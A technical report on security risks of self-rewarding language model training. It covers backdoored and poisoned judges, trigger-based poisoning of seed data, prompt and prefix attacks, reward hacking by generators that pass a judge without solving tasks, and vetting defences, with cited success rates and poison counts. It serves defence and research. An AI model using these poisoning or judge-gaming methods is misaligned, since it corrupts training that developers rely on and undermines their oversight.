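# Security risks when a model in training supplies its own training signal

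## How a model trains on its own judgements, and where attackers can get in

In self-judged training, a language model produces the scores, preferences or labels that it learns from. It writes answers as the generator and scores them as the judge. Developers turned to this method because human judgement is slow and costly to collect, and at least two large laboratories, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, have trained released models partly in this way. The method creates a security risk because an attacker who alters the model also alters the judge that scores its answers.

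Most language models first learn to continue text plausibly by training on a very large body of writing. Further training then steers them towards helpful and harmless answers, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks RLHF into four steps. Human annotators rank several outputs, the designers combine the rankings, a separate reward model learns from them to give any output a score, called the reward, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In self-judged training, the language model does the work of both the annotators and the reward model.

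### One round of the loop

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, set out the version on which much later work builds. They started from Llama 2 70B, a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) Meta had published, and trained it on two small sets of seed examples. The 3,200 examples in one set, all written by people, taught it to answer. The other set held 1,630 examples of judging, each with a question, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A model had written those justifications and scores, and the researchers kept only the ones whose ordering agreed with human rankings. Training on both sets produced a model they labelled M1, and the loop began there:

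1. A fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts in the style of eight examples. Filters throw out near-copies and prompts with unsuitable keywords or lengths.
2. M1 writes four candidate answers to each prompt, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. M1 scores each candidate from 0 to 5, under written instructions that award points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. Scores vary from run to run, so M1 scores every answer three times and the average counts.
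4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores become a preference pair, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. A tie produces no pair.
5. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, updates M1 on these pairs. The result is M2.
6. M2 writes the answers for the next round, and M2 scores them.

The DPO step is where a verdict turns into a lasting change. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, give its mathematics for this setting. Take a prompt $x$ with chosen answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$. DPO measures how much more strongly the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, leans towards the chosen answer than a reference copy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, does:

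$$\hat r=\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right]$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets the scale. Each training step then moves the weights in the direction

$$\beta\,(1-\sigma(\hat r))\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The bracket raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it shrinks once the model already prefers the chosen answer by a wide margin. Neither expression contains any measure of quality. Quality enters only through the labels, so if the judge gets a pair the wrong way round, the same arithmetic pushes the model towards the worse answer.

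The loop improved the model's answers for at least a few rounds. When OpenAI's GPT-4 compared answers to 256 test prompts, M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of them and lost on 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%. On the public benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. In the conference version of the paper, Yuan and colleagues added a fourth round, which raised the rate only to 22.97%. The model did not improve at mathematics or logical reasoning.

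The experiment also relied on more outside input than its name suggests. A fixed model wrote the prompts, human rankings filtered the judge's seed examples, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) to decide when each run should stop. A team that copies the recipe but drops these inputs to save money runs a more exposed training loop than the published one.

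### Variants

Some developers give the judge a written list of principles. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares answers using such a list, and its preferences replace human ones. This counts as self-judged training only if the model comparing the answers is also the one being trained.

Self-labelling drops the scoring step. For questions with a short final answer, the model answers the same question many times, software counts the results, and the most common answer is treated as correct. Samples that match it receive the reward. Developers often pair this with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. If the most common answer is wrong, training still rewards it and makes it more common. Because GRPO compares scores with the group average, an attacker only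 has to raise an answer's score above that average, not make it perfect.

SPIN, a self-play method that Wang and colleagues use as a comparison, always treats the human-written answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected, so the model never judges. To corrupt the labels, an attacker would have to corrupt the human-written answers.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses a loop with no written verdicts. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, $r_t(y|x)=\log\pi_{\theta_t}(y|x)$. An attacker has no judging instructions to tamper with, but an implanted answer that the model already gives with high probability earns a high reward by definition.

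Other versions have the model do more judging. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes a "meta-judge" design in which the model also evaluates its own judgements. The paper itself proposes having the model judge solutions step by step, because earlier loops did poorly in mathematics. More judging by the same model adds no outside information, though it may make more careful use of what the model has already learned.

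Models were training on their own judgements long before chatbots. In classical self-training, a classifier learns from a small labelled set, predicts labels for a larger unlabelled one, and then trains on its most confident predictions as though they were true, including any that are wrong. Language models can also give their judgements as written verdicts, which an attacker can influence with a well-placed sentence.

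### Why laboratories do this, and which ones

Yuan and colleagues argued that human preference data limits a model because people can supply only so much of it at a given quality, and because a reward model trained on it usually stays frozen while the language model keeps training. If the model is its own judge, the judge can improve along with it. *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (Simonds, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) adds an engineering reason for self-judging. Writing a program that checks answers is laborious, and for tasks such as designing a mechanical part it may cost more than the training is worth. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so a model may be able to grade work that it struggles to produce. In the paper's most self-contained experiment, Qwen 2.5 7B wrote and solved its own integration problems, while a frozen copy of the original model graded the solutions.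 The trained model scored 43% on problems from a student integration contest at MIT, an 8% improvement and just above GPT-4o's 42%.

Moonshot AI used this method to train Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. For mathematics and code, Moonshot mostly relied on software to check answers. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward", in which K2 writes several answers and then ranks them by comparing pairs against written criteria. Some criteria express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant. Others are meant to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a flaw in the scoring.

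According to the report, K2 learned to judge from a mixture of in-house and open-source preference datasets, so people outside the company wrote some of the material that taught it what a good answer is. K2 may also weigh most of the criteria against its "internal priors", so the written rules do not fully determine its verdicts. However, Moonshot kept updating the critic with results from tasks that software could verify, which ties its judgement to something outside the model. The report describes these updates as a separate process, so the actor and the critic may not share every weight at every step. A security review of any such system would need to establish early whether they do.

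A primer, *DeepSeek V3*, describes a constitutional method in which DeepSeek's earlier model also supplied its own feedback, by voting, on tasks that are hard to verify. *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train*, a set of technical notes by jianyuh (2026), reports that the next model acts as its own "generative reward model" on such tasks during training, where RLHF would normally use a separate one. According to the laboratory's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialist models then teach a single final model, which learns to match their word-by-word probabilities on text it has generated itself. If self-judging had corrupted one specialist, this step could carry the corruption into the released model. This is an inference from the design, not a measured result.

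### The vocabulary of attacks

Data poisoning means placing harmful examples in training data to change what a model learns. An attacker can do this without breaking into any system. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) models the attacker as someone who can influence public data that a developer might later collect. Poisoning is hard to detect in this threat model because the dataset is too large to inspect and the effects of poisoning are hard to distinguish from those of noisy data or imperfect training.

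A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word or phrase. Without the trigger the model may behave normally, so it can pass ordinary tests. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes experiments in which poisoned fine-tuning examples made a model give a predefined response whenever a trigger phrase appeared. It also covers work by Rando and Tramèr and by Shi and colleagues on backdoors in reward models, where a trigger phrase distorts the reward. They attacked the standard RLHF process, in which the reward model is separate from the generator. In self-judged training, one backdoored model would both write the answers and give undeserved reward to those containing the trigger, so the loop could teach it to produce the trigger. This is again an inference from a setup with separate models.

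Prompt injection is text in the material a model is processing that the model follows as an instruction. A judge processes answers, so an answer containing instructions about what score to give is an attempted injection. Outside training, an injection doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect ends with the conversation. In a training loop, the effect can outlast the conversation because the judge's verdict becomes a label used to update the weights.

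Researchers usually report an attack's strength as its success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) also records other properties that a defender should ask about: how much of the data the attacker had to poison, whether the effect survives further training, and whether the poisoned examples are "clean-label", meaning that a person checking them by hand would find their labels correct. A single success rate is ambiguous for a model that both generates and judges, because a trigger might reliably cause wrong judgements but rarely affect generation, or the reverse. The two cases call for different tests.

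### Six ways in

The table follows the loop from seed data to the released system. Its last column gives the role that changes first and what happens when the judge shares weights with the generator.

| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | Role that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Seed data | The ability to publish or edit examples in a dataset that the developer collects, or a job labelling them | Both, since the same fine-tuning teaches answering and judging |
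| Starting checkpoint | The ability to publish a tampered model that the developer downloads, or write access to stored weights | Both, before the first round |
| Prompt stream | Influence over the questions that enter the loop, their selection, or the template around them | The judge's verdicts first; both roles after the next update |
| Text of the judged answer | Control of something the generator quotes or copies, such as a web page or a tool's output | The judge's verdict on that answer; both roles after the next update |
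| Judge's instructions | Write access to the training code, its settings or the file that holds the scoring criteria | The judge, on every answer; both roles after the next update |
| Feedback after release | An ordinary user account, or control of a page or tool that the system uses, if the system learns from such contact | The generator first; both roles if the update reaches shared weights |

The access an attack requires is only a rough guide to the damage it can do. Rewriting the judge's instructions affects every verdict, but the attacker needs a compromised account inside the developer's organisation, and comparing files would reveal the change. An attacker needs almost nothing to work through feedback collected after release.

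An attacker who controls only the prompts can still corrupt training, even though prompts carry no labels. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, tested two such attacks in loops where one model both answered questions and judged the answers. The first attack concentrated training on questions where the model's verdicts disagreed most with those of GPT-5, the outside standard. The second put short prefixes before the questions, tuned to raise the model's scores for its own answers without improving them. Neither attack changed the training recipe. On a safety task, three rounds of training lowered Llama-3.2-3B's answer quality, as scored by GPT-5, from 88.6% to 39.9% under the first attack and to 32.1% under the second.

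The attacks account for only the last 5.5 and 13.3 points of those drops, because the same model fell to 45.4% with no attacker present. The larger models are better evidence of the attacks' effect because they were stable on clean prompts and their quality still dropped sharply under attack. Both attacks assume that the attacker can sample the model's answers and see how it scores them, which someone who only contributes questions to a public dataset usually cannot do. Keeping intermediate checkpoints and scores private would make these attacks harder, though an attacker might partly succeed using a similar public model.

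### What disappears when the roles merge

One reason Coyne gives for heeding human annotators is that their judgements are independent evidence. If annotators call an answer harmful, a designer who thought it harmless has reason to reconsider. Coyne is writing about people, but the argument also shows what is missing when a model judges its own answers. Whatever taught the model to write a bad answer may also have taught it to approve of that answer, in which case its approval is very weak evidence that the answer is good. Written principles restore part of the loss by applying the designers' own views to cases they have no time to consider, which Coyne calls extension, but they don't provide an independent judgement.

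Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores from the model, which smooths out random variation between runs. Averaging does not correct a mistake that the model makes every time, nor does it catch an error written convincingly enough to fool the model on every reading.

When DeepSeek tested its V4 model on formal mathematics, one setup used the model's own verification to filter candidate solutions, and the survivors guided an attempt at a formal proof. The attempt counted only if a strict proof checker accepted it, so a mistake in self-verification could waste effort but could not turn a false proof into a success. A self-judged training loop has no such check on the model's verdicts.

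Shared weights add a further problem, because the judge can get worse as training proceeds. Zhu and colleagues analyse a single update. Let $L_{\mathrm{judge}}$ be a loss that is low when the model's verdicts agree with an outside standard, and let $g$ be the gradient that training follows to improve its answers. A small step of size $\eta$ changes the judging loss by approximately

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{\mathrm{judge}},\,g\rangle$$

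If the two gradients point broadly the same way, the inner product is positive and the loss falls, so training the model to write better answers also makes it a better judge. Yuan and colleagues observed this case. Wrong labels can change the direction of $g$ enough to make the inner product negative. A step meant to improve the answers then makes the model a worse judge, and the model uses that worse judgement to label the next round. This argument covers only one step on a fixed batch of data, so it does not prove that a loop with some bad labels must collapse.

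Zhu and colleagues flipped a controlled fraction of Llama-3.1-8B's correct verdicts, then trained the model both in a normal self-judged loop and with a judge whose weights stayed frozen. The two runs shared their first update, so any later gap between them came from feedback. When the labels began at 72.1% agreement with GPT-5, answer quality fell a further 12.8 points by the third round in the self-judged loop, but 0.1 points with the frozen judge. When agreement began at 17.0%, quality fell a further 48.8 points in the self-judged loop and 6.0 points with the frozen judge.

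In the milder case, the shared first update had lowered performance by only about half a point, so a developer who checked the model after one round would have seen almost nothing wrong. The judge's starting quality mattered a great deal. This model improved clearly over three rounds when initial agreement was at least 84.8%, barely changed at about 80.6%, and lost 13.3 points at 72.1%. The harmful range was different for Llama-3.2-3B, so other projects cannot safely use these percentages as thresholds.

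### Attacks, and faults that grow without one

A self-training loop can collapse without an attacker. Simonds and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, using a fixed copy of the model as judge and testing four sets of judging instructions. The judge received only the text inside the answer tags, so that persuasive commentary elsewhere could not sway it. Under the three less explicit sets of instructions, the generator still found answers that earned the reward without solving the puzzle, and the judge's ability to reject wrong answers fell substantially. Under the most explicit set, training improved performance by about 20% over the baseline, roughly the same gain as with a formal checker.

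Training can exploit loopholes in the judge's instructions without an attacker, because it favours whatever raises the reward. An outsider who obtained those instructions could look for the same loopholes on purpose. However, a generator can still improve with an imperfect judge. On a set of simple integrals, the generator kept improving even though the same kind of judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones.

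A less obvious fault appears when the chosen and rejected answers become similar. Wang and colleagues tracked Llama3.1-8B through successive rounds of ordinary self-rewarding training and found that the quality gap between the two answers, as scored by GPT-4o-mini, shrank ninefold. They proved that the bracket in the DPO expression shrinks as the model's internal representations of the two answers get closer, which weakens the learning signal. The direct harm is wasted computation. Wang and colleagues did not test whether this also helps an attacker, but it could, because once ordinary pairs contribute little, a few planted pairs with a sharp contrast would make up more of the remaining signal.

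Errors that arise without an attacker follow the model's existing weaknesses, and checking a random sample of verdicts against known answers gives a fair idea of how common they are. An attacker can choose where errors occur, for example by planting a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. A random sample will almost never contain that phrase, so the judge's measured accuracy can stay excellent. Attackers also adapt to defences. Protecting against them therefore requires controlling who can write to each entry point and testing for backdoor triggers, in addition to routine accuracy checks.

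One measure can reduce the damage both when an attacker interferes and when the model degrades on its own. Zhu and colleagues used 16 sample question-and-answer pairs to find the directions in the weights that most affect the model's verdicts, then halved the part of every update that lay along those directions. This raised the final answer quality of Llama-3.2-3B from 32.1% to 66.6% with the score-raising prefixes in place, and from 45.4% to 84.4% with no attacker, still below the model's starting 88.6%. A team that sees its loop failing can thus stop the updates and return to an earlier checkpoint before it knows the cause. It still has to find the cause by repeating the run on prompts and seed data of known origin, because an attacker who still has access to either will spoil the restored run too.

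## Vetting the data that teach the model both to answer and to judge

In a self-judged loop like Yuan and colleagues', the seed data include examples of answering and examples of judging, and both train the same weights. An attacker who can add examples of both kinds can teach the model to behave badly when a trigger appears and to score that behaviour highly. Vetting the seed data therefore means checking what teaches the model to judge as well as what teaches it to answer.

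Standard RLHF is harder to poison than self-judged training because the generator's example answers and the reward model's rankings often come from different sources. If an attacker poisons only the example answers, a sound reward model gives the bad behaviour low scores and training suppresses it. If the attacker poisons only the rankings, the reward model gives high scores to answers that the generator rarely writes. Poisoning both requires access to two datasets, whereas in self-judged training one supplier of seed data may be able to do it alone.

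### A worked illustration

The numbers here are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the loop draws $k$ candidate answers to a prompt that contains the trigger, and each candidate is bad with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one candidate is bad is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With four candidates and a $p$ of 5%, the chance that at least one is bad is 18.5%, so the judge sees a bad answer for about 185 of every 1,000 triggered prompts. DPO makes the behaviour rarer if a clean judge rejects that answer, and more common if a poisoned judge chooses it. If a round of training with the poisoned judge raises $p$ to 20%, the chance becomes 59%, and the next 1,000 triggered prompts yield about 590 preference pairs that teach the behaviour. The actual increase in $p$ from one round depends on the training settings.

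Either half of this attack achieves little on its own. If $p$ is zero, a poisoned judge has no bad answer to select, and if the judge is clean, all 185 pairs train the model out of the behaviour. Drawing more candidates makes a poisoned judge more dangerous. Drawing eight instead of four raises the first-round figure from 18.5% to 33.7%.

The trigger also has to appear in the training loop. In Yuan and colleagues' design, a fixed model wrote new prompts, and a rare phrase planted in the seed data would seldom reappear in them. An attacker could get round this by influencing the prompts or by putting the trigger in the answers. With a trigger in the answers, the generator learns to write a particular word and the judge learns to reward it, whatever the prompt.

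### How little it takes to corrupt a judge

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested a trigger in the answers, with separate models as generator and judge. They trained the generator, a Llama 3 8B model, on data in which every example contained the trigger, so that the model always included it in its answers. They fine-tuned the judge, Mistral 7B, on up to 100,000 answers graded from 1 to 5. They poisoned 10% of those graded answers and ran the pair on 80 test questions, under three assumptions about the attacker's access. In the results below, the trigger is a rare word.

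| Attacker's access | What the attacker controls | Average score, before and after | Answers given the top score, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal: publishing text that a developer later collects | The text of the examples | 1.31 to 2.33 | 1.25% |
| Partial: working as an annotator | The text and the scores | 1.35 to 2.96 | 25% |
| Full: supplying tampered weights, or sabotage from inside | The text, the scores and the choice of examples to poison | 1.51 to 4.90 | 93.8% |

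The answers had not improved. GPT-4o-mini, as an outside judge, gave them about 1.6 on average in all three cases.

The paper's best-known figure comes from the full-access case. When Tong and colleagues cut the poisoned share to 1%, the attacker's score still rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and 81.2% of its answers received the top score. Because this result assumes full access, it does not show what an ordinary contributor to a public dataset could do. The percentage is also hard to apply to other projects, because the number of examples it represents depends on the size of the dataset. One per cent of 100,000 examples is 1,000, but 1% of Yuan and colleagues' 1,630 judging examples is only 16, and the experiment does not show whether 16 would be enough.

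Subtler triggers, based on a particular writing style or sentence structure, did not raise scores under minimal access. Under partial access, the style trigger raised the average score to 4.62, but the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%. A routine accuracy check should catch that drop. Judges that compare two answers, as Kimi K2's does, were also vulnerable. Full access raised the attacker's win rate against a reference model from 22.5% to 95%, but partial access gave no advantage in that test.

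The trigger could also be in the question or the scoring criteria of the training examples. Under full access, the average score rose to 3.81 with the trigger in the question and 4.44 with it in the scoring criteria. Reviewers who read only the answers in a judging dataset would miss the trigger in either place.

The most effective repair that Tong and colleagues tried was model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base:

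$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\tfrac12\,\theta_A+\tfrac12\,\theta_B$$

Merging a judge that scores single answers with one that compares pairs lowered the full-access attacker's average score from 4.90 to 1.62 and the share of top scores to zero, even though both judges were poisoned. Agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose from 45% to 53.8%. Further fine-tuning on clean data lowered the average only to 2.79, and showing the judge a few worked examples of sound grading hardly helped. Merging did not weaken the minimal-access attack, whose average stayed at about 2.4.

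Before the first round of a self-judged loop, a developer could fine-tune two copies of the base model on seed sets from different suppliers and average the two models' weights. Nobody seems to have tested whether this removes a backdoor from the generator as well as the judge, or whether later rounds would rebuild it from whatever remains.

### From a corrupted judge to a corrupted generator

A backdoored judge does not automatically produce a backdoored generator. Rando and Tramèr (2023) tested this in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, an early study of standard RLHF. Their attacker was an annotator who added a trigger word to harmful prompts and marked the more harmful of two answers as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, about 212 conversations, cut a 7-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on triggered test pairs from 73.3% to 42.5%, so it preferred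 the harmful answer more often than not. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs stayed at about 74%.

Corrupting the language model trained on those rewards took about ten times as much poisoned data, roughly 5% of the total. Rando and Tramèr pointed out that an annotator can neither choose nor label what the generator writes during reinforcement learning. The attack succeeded with 3% of the data poisoned when they trained for two passes instead of one, or when the poisoned data covered a single topic, though the single-topic backdoor generalised poorly to other harmful requests.

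The reward model and the generator both started from a model fine-tuned on the preferred answers in the poisoned dataset. Both had therefore learned from the same poisoned data before their training diverged, yet the attack still needed 5% of the data to be poisoned. For self-judged training, this is some evidence against assuming that a tiny amount of poisoned data is enough when both roles share a seed set. However, the reward model did not keep learning alongside the generator, so the experiment had no feedback from one round to the next.

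In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) poisoned successive training stages of Llama 3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3, separately and together. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and its data included 4,500 examples of refusing harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of these refusals, or 90 examples, made the model comply with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training afterwards reduced that rate to nearly zero, so a developer who tested at that point would conclude that the backdoor was gone.

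It could still return. In the pipeline with a separate reward model, poisoning 5% of the reward model's data had almost no effect when the fine-tuning data were clean. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both, the attack success rate rose sharply in the larger models, while the smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, resisted. Neither set of poisoned examples would have looked dangerous to someone testing that stage alone. (Rando and Tramèr say that their attack works even with clean fine-tuning data. The two studies used different models and measured harm differently, which may explain the conflict.)

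With DPO, poisoning the preference data was effective by itself. On the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs gave a 92.8% attack success rate. Poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the pairs gave 100%. Poisoning up to 4% of the refusals alone gave 0%.

Applying this result to self-judged training is a fairly direct inference. Sanderson and colleagues had to poison two datasets because one taught the model to misbehave and the other made the training signal reward misbehavior. A model that learned both from one seed set would write the corrupted preference labels itself. The attacker would still need enough prompts containing the trigger in the training loop. Using the illustration's numbers, about 5.4% of all prompts would have to contain the trigger for 1% of the pairs to be corrupt in the first round, and about 1.7% once the bad-answer rate had reached 20%.

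The study also has two findings that help defenders. First, when the attackers at the two stages used different triggers, each trigger worked independently, and the later poison dominated if both were present. Attackers who do not coordinate therefore gain little from each other. Second, a clean DPO stage between poisoned fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with a poisoned reward model suppressed the earlier backdoor so much that the reward model could not revive it. A round of preference training on trusted human labels before self-judging begins might do the same, but this is not guaranteed. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports that clean training strengthened one dormant backdoor, though not one planted at a 2% poison rate.

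### Poisoned prompts can defeat a sound checker

Many developers use verifiable rewards where they can, so that a program rather than a model checks the final answer. Sanderson and colleagues describe GRPO with such rewards as essentially robust to preference poisoning, because it uses no outside preference labels. However, attackers can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors this way without altering the checker.

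Each poisoned prompt combined a checkable question with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request also failed to answer the question. Refusal then earned no reward, while a harmful response with the right final answer earned full reward. The checker worked correctly, since it assessed only the final answer. Over many samples, GRPO reinforced the occasional harmful responses until the model usually gave them when the trigger was present.

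About 200 poisoned prompts were enough for the attack to work in training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 prompts. Across five models and three kinds of task, the attack success rate with the trigger rose from 9–25% to 60–76%. Without the trigger, the models remained about as safe as models trained on clean data, and they improved about as much at mathematics, science and coding. Guo and colleagues also found that the amount of clean data made little difference as long as the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same.

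Supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples for a similar effect on familiar requests, but the backdoor it left was easier to remove. Two defences designed for backdoors cut the fine-tuned backdoor's success rate to between 23.5% and 28.5%, while the one planted through reinforcement learning still succeeded 57% to 61% of the time. The attack's trigger is a lengthy set of instructions rather than a word, so a reviewer looking for odd prompts has a fair chance of noticing it.

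The models in these experiments did not judge their own answers, but the results matter to developers who combine self-judging with training on verifiable tasks. Moonshot did this when it kept updating Kimi K2's critic with results from verifiable tasks. If poisoned prompts entered the verifiable part of such a system, the updates could also teach the critic to approve of harmful answers, though this remains untested.

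### Whether to count examples or percentages

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger clean datasets did not make models harder to poison, although developers have often assumed that clean data dilute the poison. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using poisoned documents meant to make them produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant this behaviour and 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

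Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the result for a given number of poisoned examples. They did not test judging or whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training, so the figure of 250 is not a threshold for corrupting a judge.

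By contrast, the percentage of poisoned examples mattered for the attack in *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), which made models generally favorable toward a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, without a trigger. In that attack, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

A theoretical result suggests why the two might differ. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, consider an attacker who can only swap the chosen and rejected answers in a fixed DPO dataset. They analyse a simplified model whose preferences depend on a weighted sum of fixed features. In that model, each swap shifts the training gradient by a constant vector of length at most $2\beta$, where $\beta$ is DPO's scaling constant. To make training settle at the attacker's target, the swaps must cancel the gradient $g^\dagger$ that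 the clean data produce there, to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The number of swapped pairs, $|\mathcal F|$, must therefore satisfy

$$|\mathcal F|\ \ge\ \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert_2-\varepsilon}{2\beta}$$

The gradient is a sum over all the pairs. If the attacker wants a broad change in behaviour, most clean pairs oppose it, and $g^\dagger$ grows with the dataset. If the target differs from ordinary behaviour only when a rare trigger appears, clean pairs hardly oppose it, and adding more of them changes little. This interpretation would fit both findings, but Yang and colleagues do not offer it. It is also harder to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's finding that two passes over 3% poison implanted a weaker backdoor than one pass over 5%, even though the model was trained on more poisoned prompts in total.

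The bound covers one fixed dataset. In a self-judged loop, the judge labels new pairs each round, so an attacker who has corrupted the judge doesn't need to swap each pair individually. A developer should limit both the number and the share of examples that any one supplier contributes. A supplier who provides 300 of 100,000 examples contributes only 0.3% of the data but may still be able to plant a backdoor.

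### The joint attack remains untested

No published experiment appears to have poisoned the seed data of a loop in which one model both answers and judges, and then followed both roles through training. The closest tests attack the prompts instead. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, one model held both roles, and the attackers chose or altered its questions but did not poison its seed data. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes injecting harmful prompts into self-labelling by majority vote. The injected prompts could amplify either safe or harmful behaviour, and also affected mathematical accuracy. Because a majority vote involves no written verdict, this design does not show whether a model can learn to approve of its own planted behaviour.

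The evidence for the joint attack comes from separate studies of its parts. Tong and colleagues showed that fine-tuning data can backdoor a judge, and Sanderson and colleagues showed that it can backdoor a generator. Zhu and colleagues found that wrong verdicts do more harm when the judge shares the generator's weights than when the judge is frozen. Together, these results make the attack plausible enough to defend against, but they give no estimate of how much poisoned data it would take.

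A developer could find out on a small model without much expense. They would prepare four versions of the seed set, with poison in only the answering examples, only the judging examples, both or neither. Training on each version once with a self-updating judge and once with a frozen one would separate the effect of the poisoned seed data from the effect of feedback. The developer should measure both how often the trigger produces the bad behaviour and how often the judge approves of it, since either could rise without the other.

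### A procedure for vetting

Developers should record the origin of every example before training on it, including the supplier or annotator, the collection date and any model that wrote or edited the text. The record should also include a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does, because public datasets can change after publication. Tong and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe how an attacker can buy an expired web domain that a dataset still links to and put new content there. A list of hashes also makes it possible to detect missing examples. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* notes that researchers have hardly studied poisoning by deletion, which inspecting the remaining examples would not expose.

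If the answering data and the judging data come from separate sources, an attacker has to compromise both and use a matching trigger. Rando and Tramèr suggest a similar separation within the judging data, with one annotator writing the prompt and another ranking the answers. Their attack also assumed that the prompts used to train the reward model would appear again during reinforcement learning. Drawing the reinforcement learning prompts from a third source prevents this reuse. Even with these measures, the judge isn't independent of the generator, because the two share weights, and harmful answering examples alone might shift the model's verdicts somewhat.

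The next step is screening, which should cover every field: the prompt, the answer, the scoring criteria, the written justification and the score. Comparing each supplier's word counts with a trusted reference can expose rare tokens and repeated phrases. To catch swapped labels, a second annotator who has not seen the original scores can regrade a sample. Yuan and colleagues' filter against human rankings served a similar purpose. Because of Guo and colleagues' attack, a person should read long prompts that impose unusual rules. Any separate model that helps with screening should not be a copy of the model in training or share its starting checkpoint, since a backdoor in that checkpoint could affect both.

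If screening turns up deliberately poisoned examples, dropping everything from their supplier is safer than removing only the flagged examples, because the screen may have missed others. The developer can't do this without provenance records, which is a good reason to create them before screening.

Finally, developers should hold back a clean set of examples, written and graded by people they know, and store it where the training process cannot change it. The set provides the reference for word counts and a baseline for comparing the model's answers and verdicts before and after fine-tuning. Developers can also use it to repair the model, through the clean fine-tuning or clean preference training described above. Examples used for repair are no longer useful for testing, so the set needs a separate part for each. Good results on the set do not rule out a backdoor, since Rando and Tramèr's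 poisoned reward models kept their normal accuracy on clean pairs.

### What screening misses

Checking for wrong labels cannot find poisoned examples that are labeled correctly. In Tong and colleagues' minimal-access attack, the attacker inserted the trigger, a rare word, into answers that already deserved the top score, so regrading would have confirmed every label. The judge still learned to associate the word with high scores, although the effect was much weaker than with false labels. Searching for strange words can miss triggers like the ordinary-sounding sentence that Sanderson and colleagues used.

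Draganov and colleagues tested how well screening works when nothing in the text looks wrong. A model with a hidden instruction to favour a chosen subject wrote short answers to general questions, and filters removed every visible reference to that subject. Models trained on the remaining text still picked up the preference. The attack survived all 11 data-level measures they tried, including a control that deleted a tenth of the examples at random. In another measure, GPT-5.1-mini filtered the data using a full description of the attack, including its target. In a third, a model rewrote every answer. A classifier trained on known poisoned examples did no better, but it was weak, picking the right one of five categories about 30% of the time.

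Most of these experiments used datasets in which every example came from the compromised model, which is an extreme case. Since the attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, limiting each supplier's share should weaken it, but filtering for content would not. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance records with audits of whole datasets and of the trained model. They found that audits of the model sometimes detected the attack, but less reliably when it depended on a trigger.

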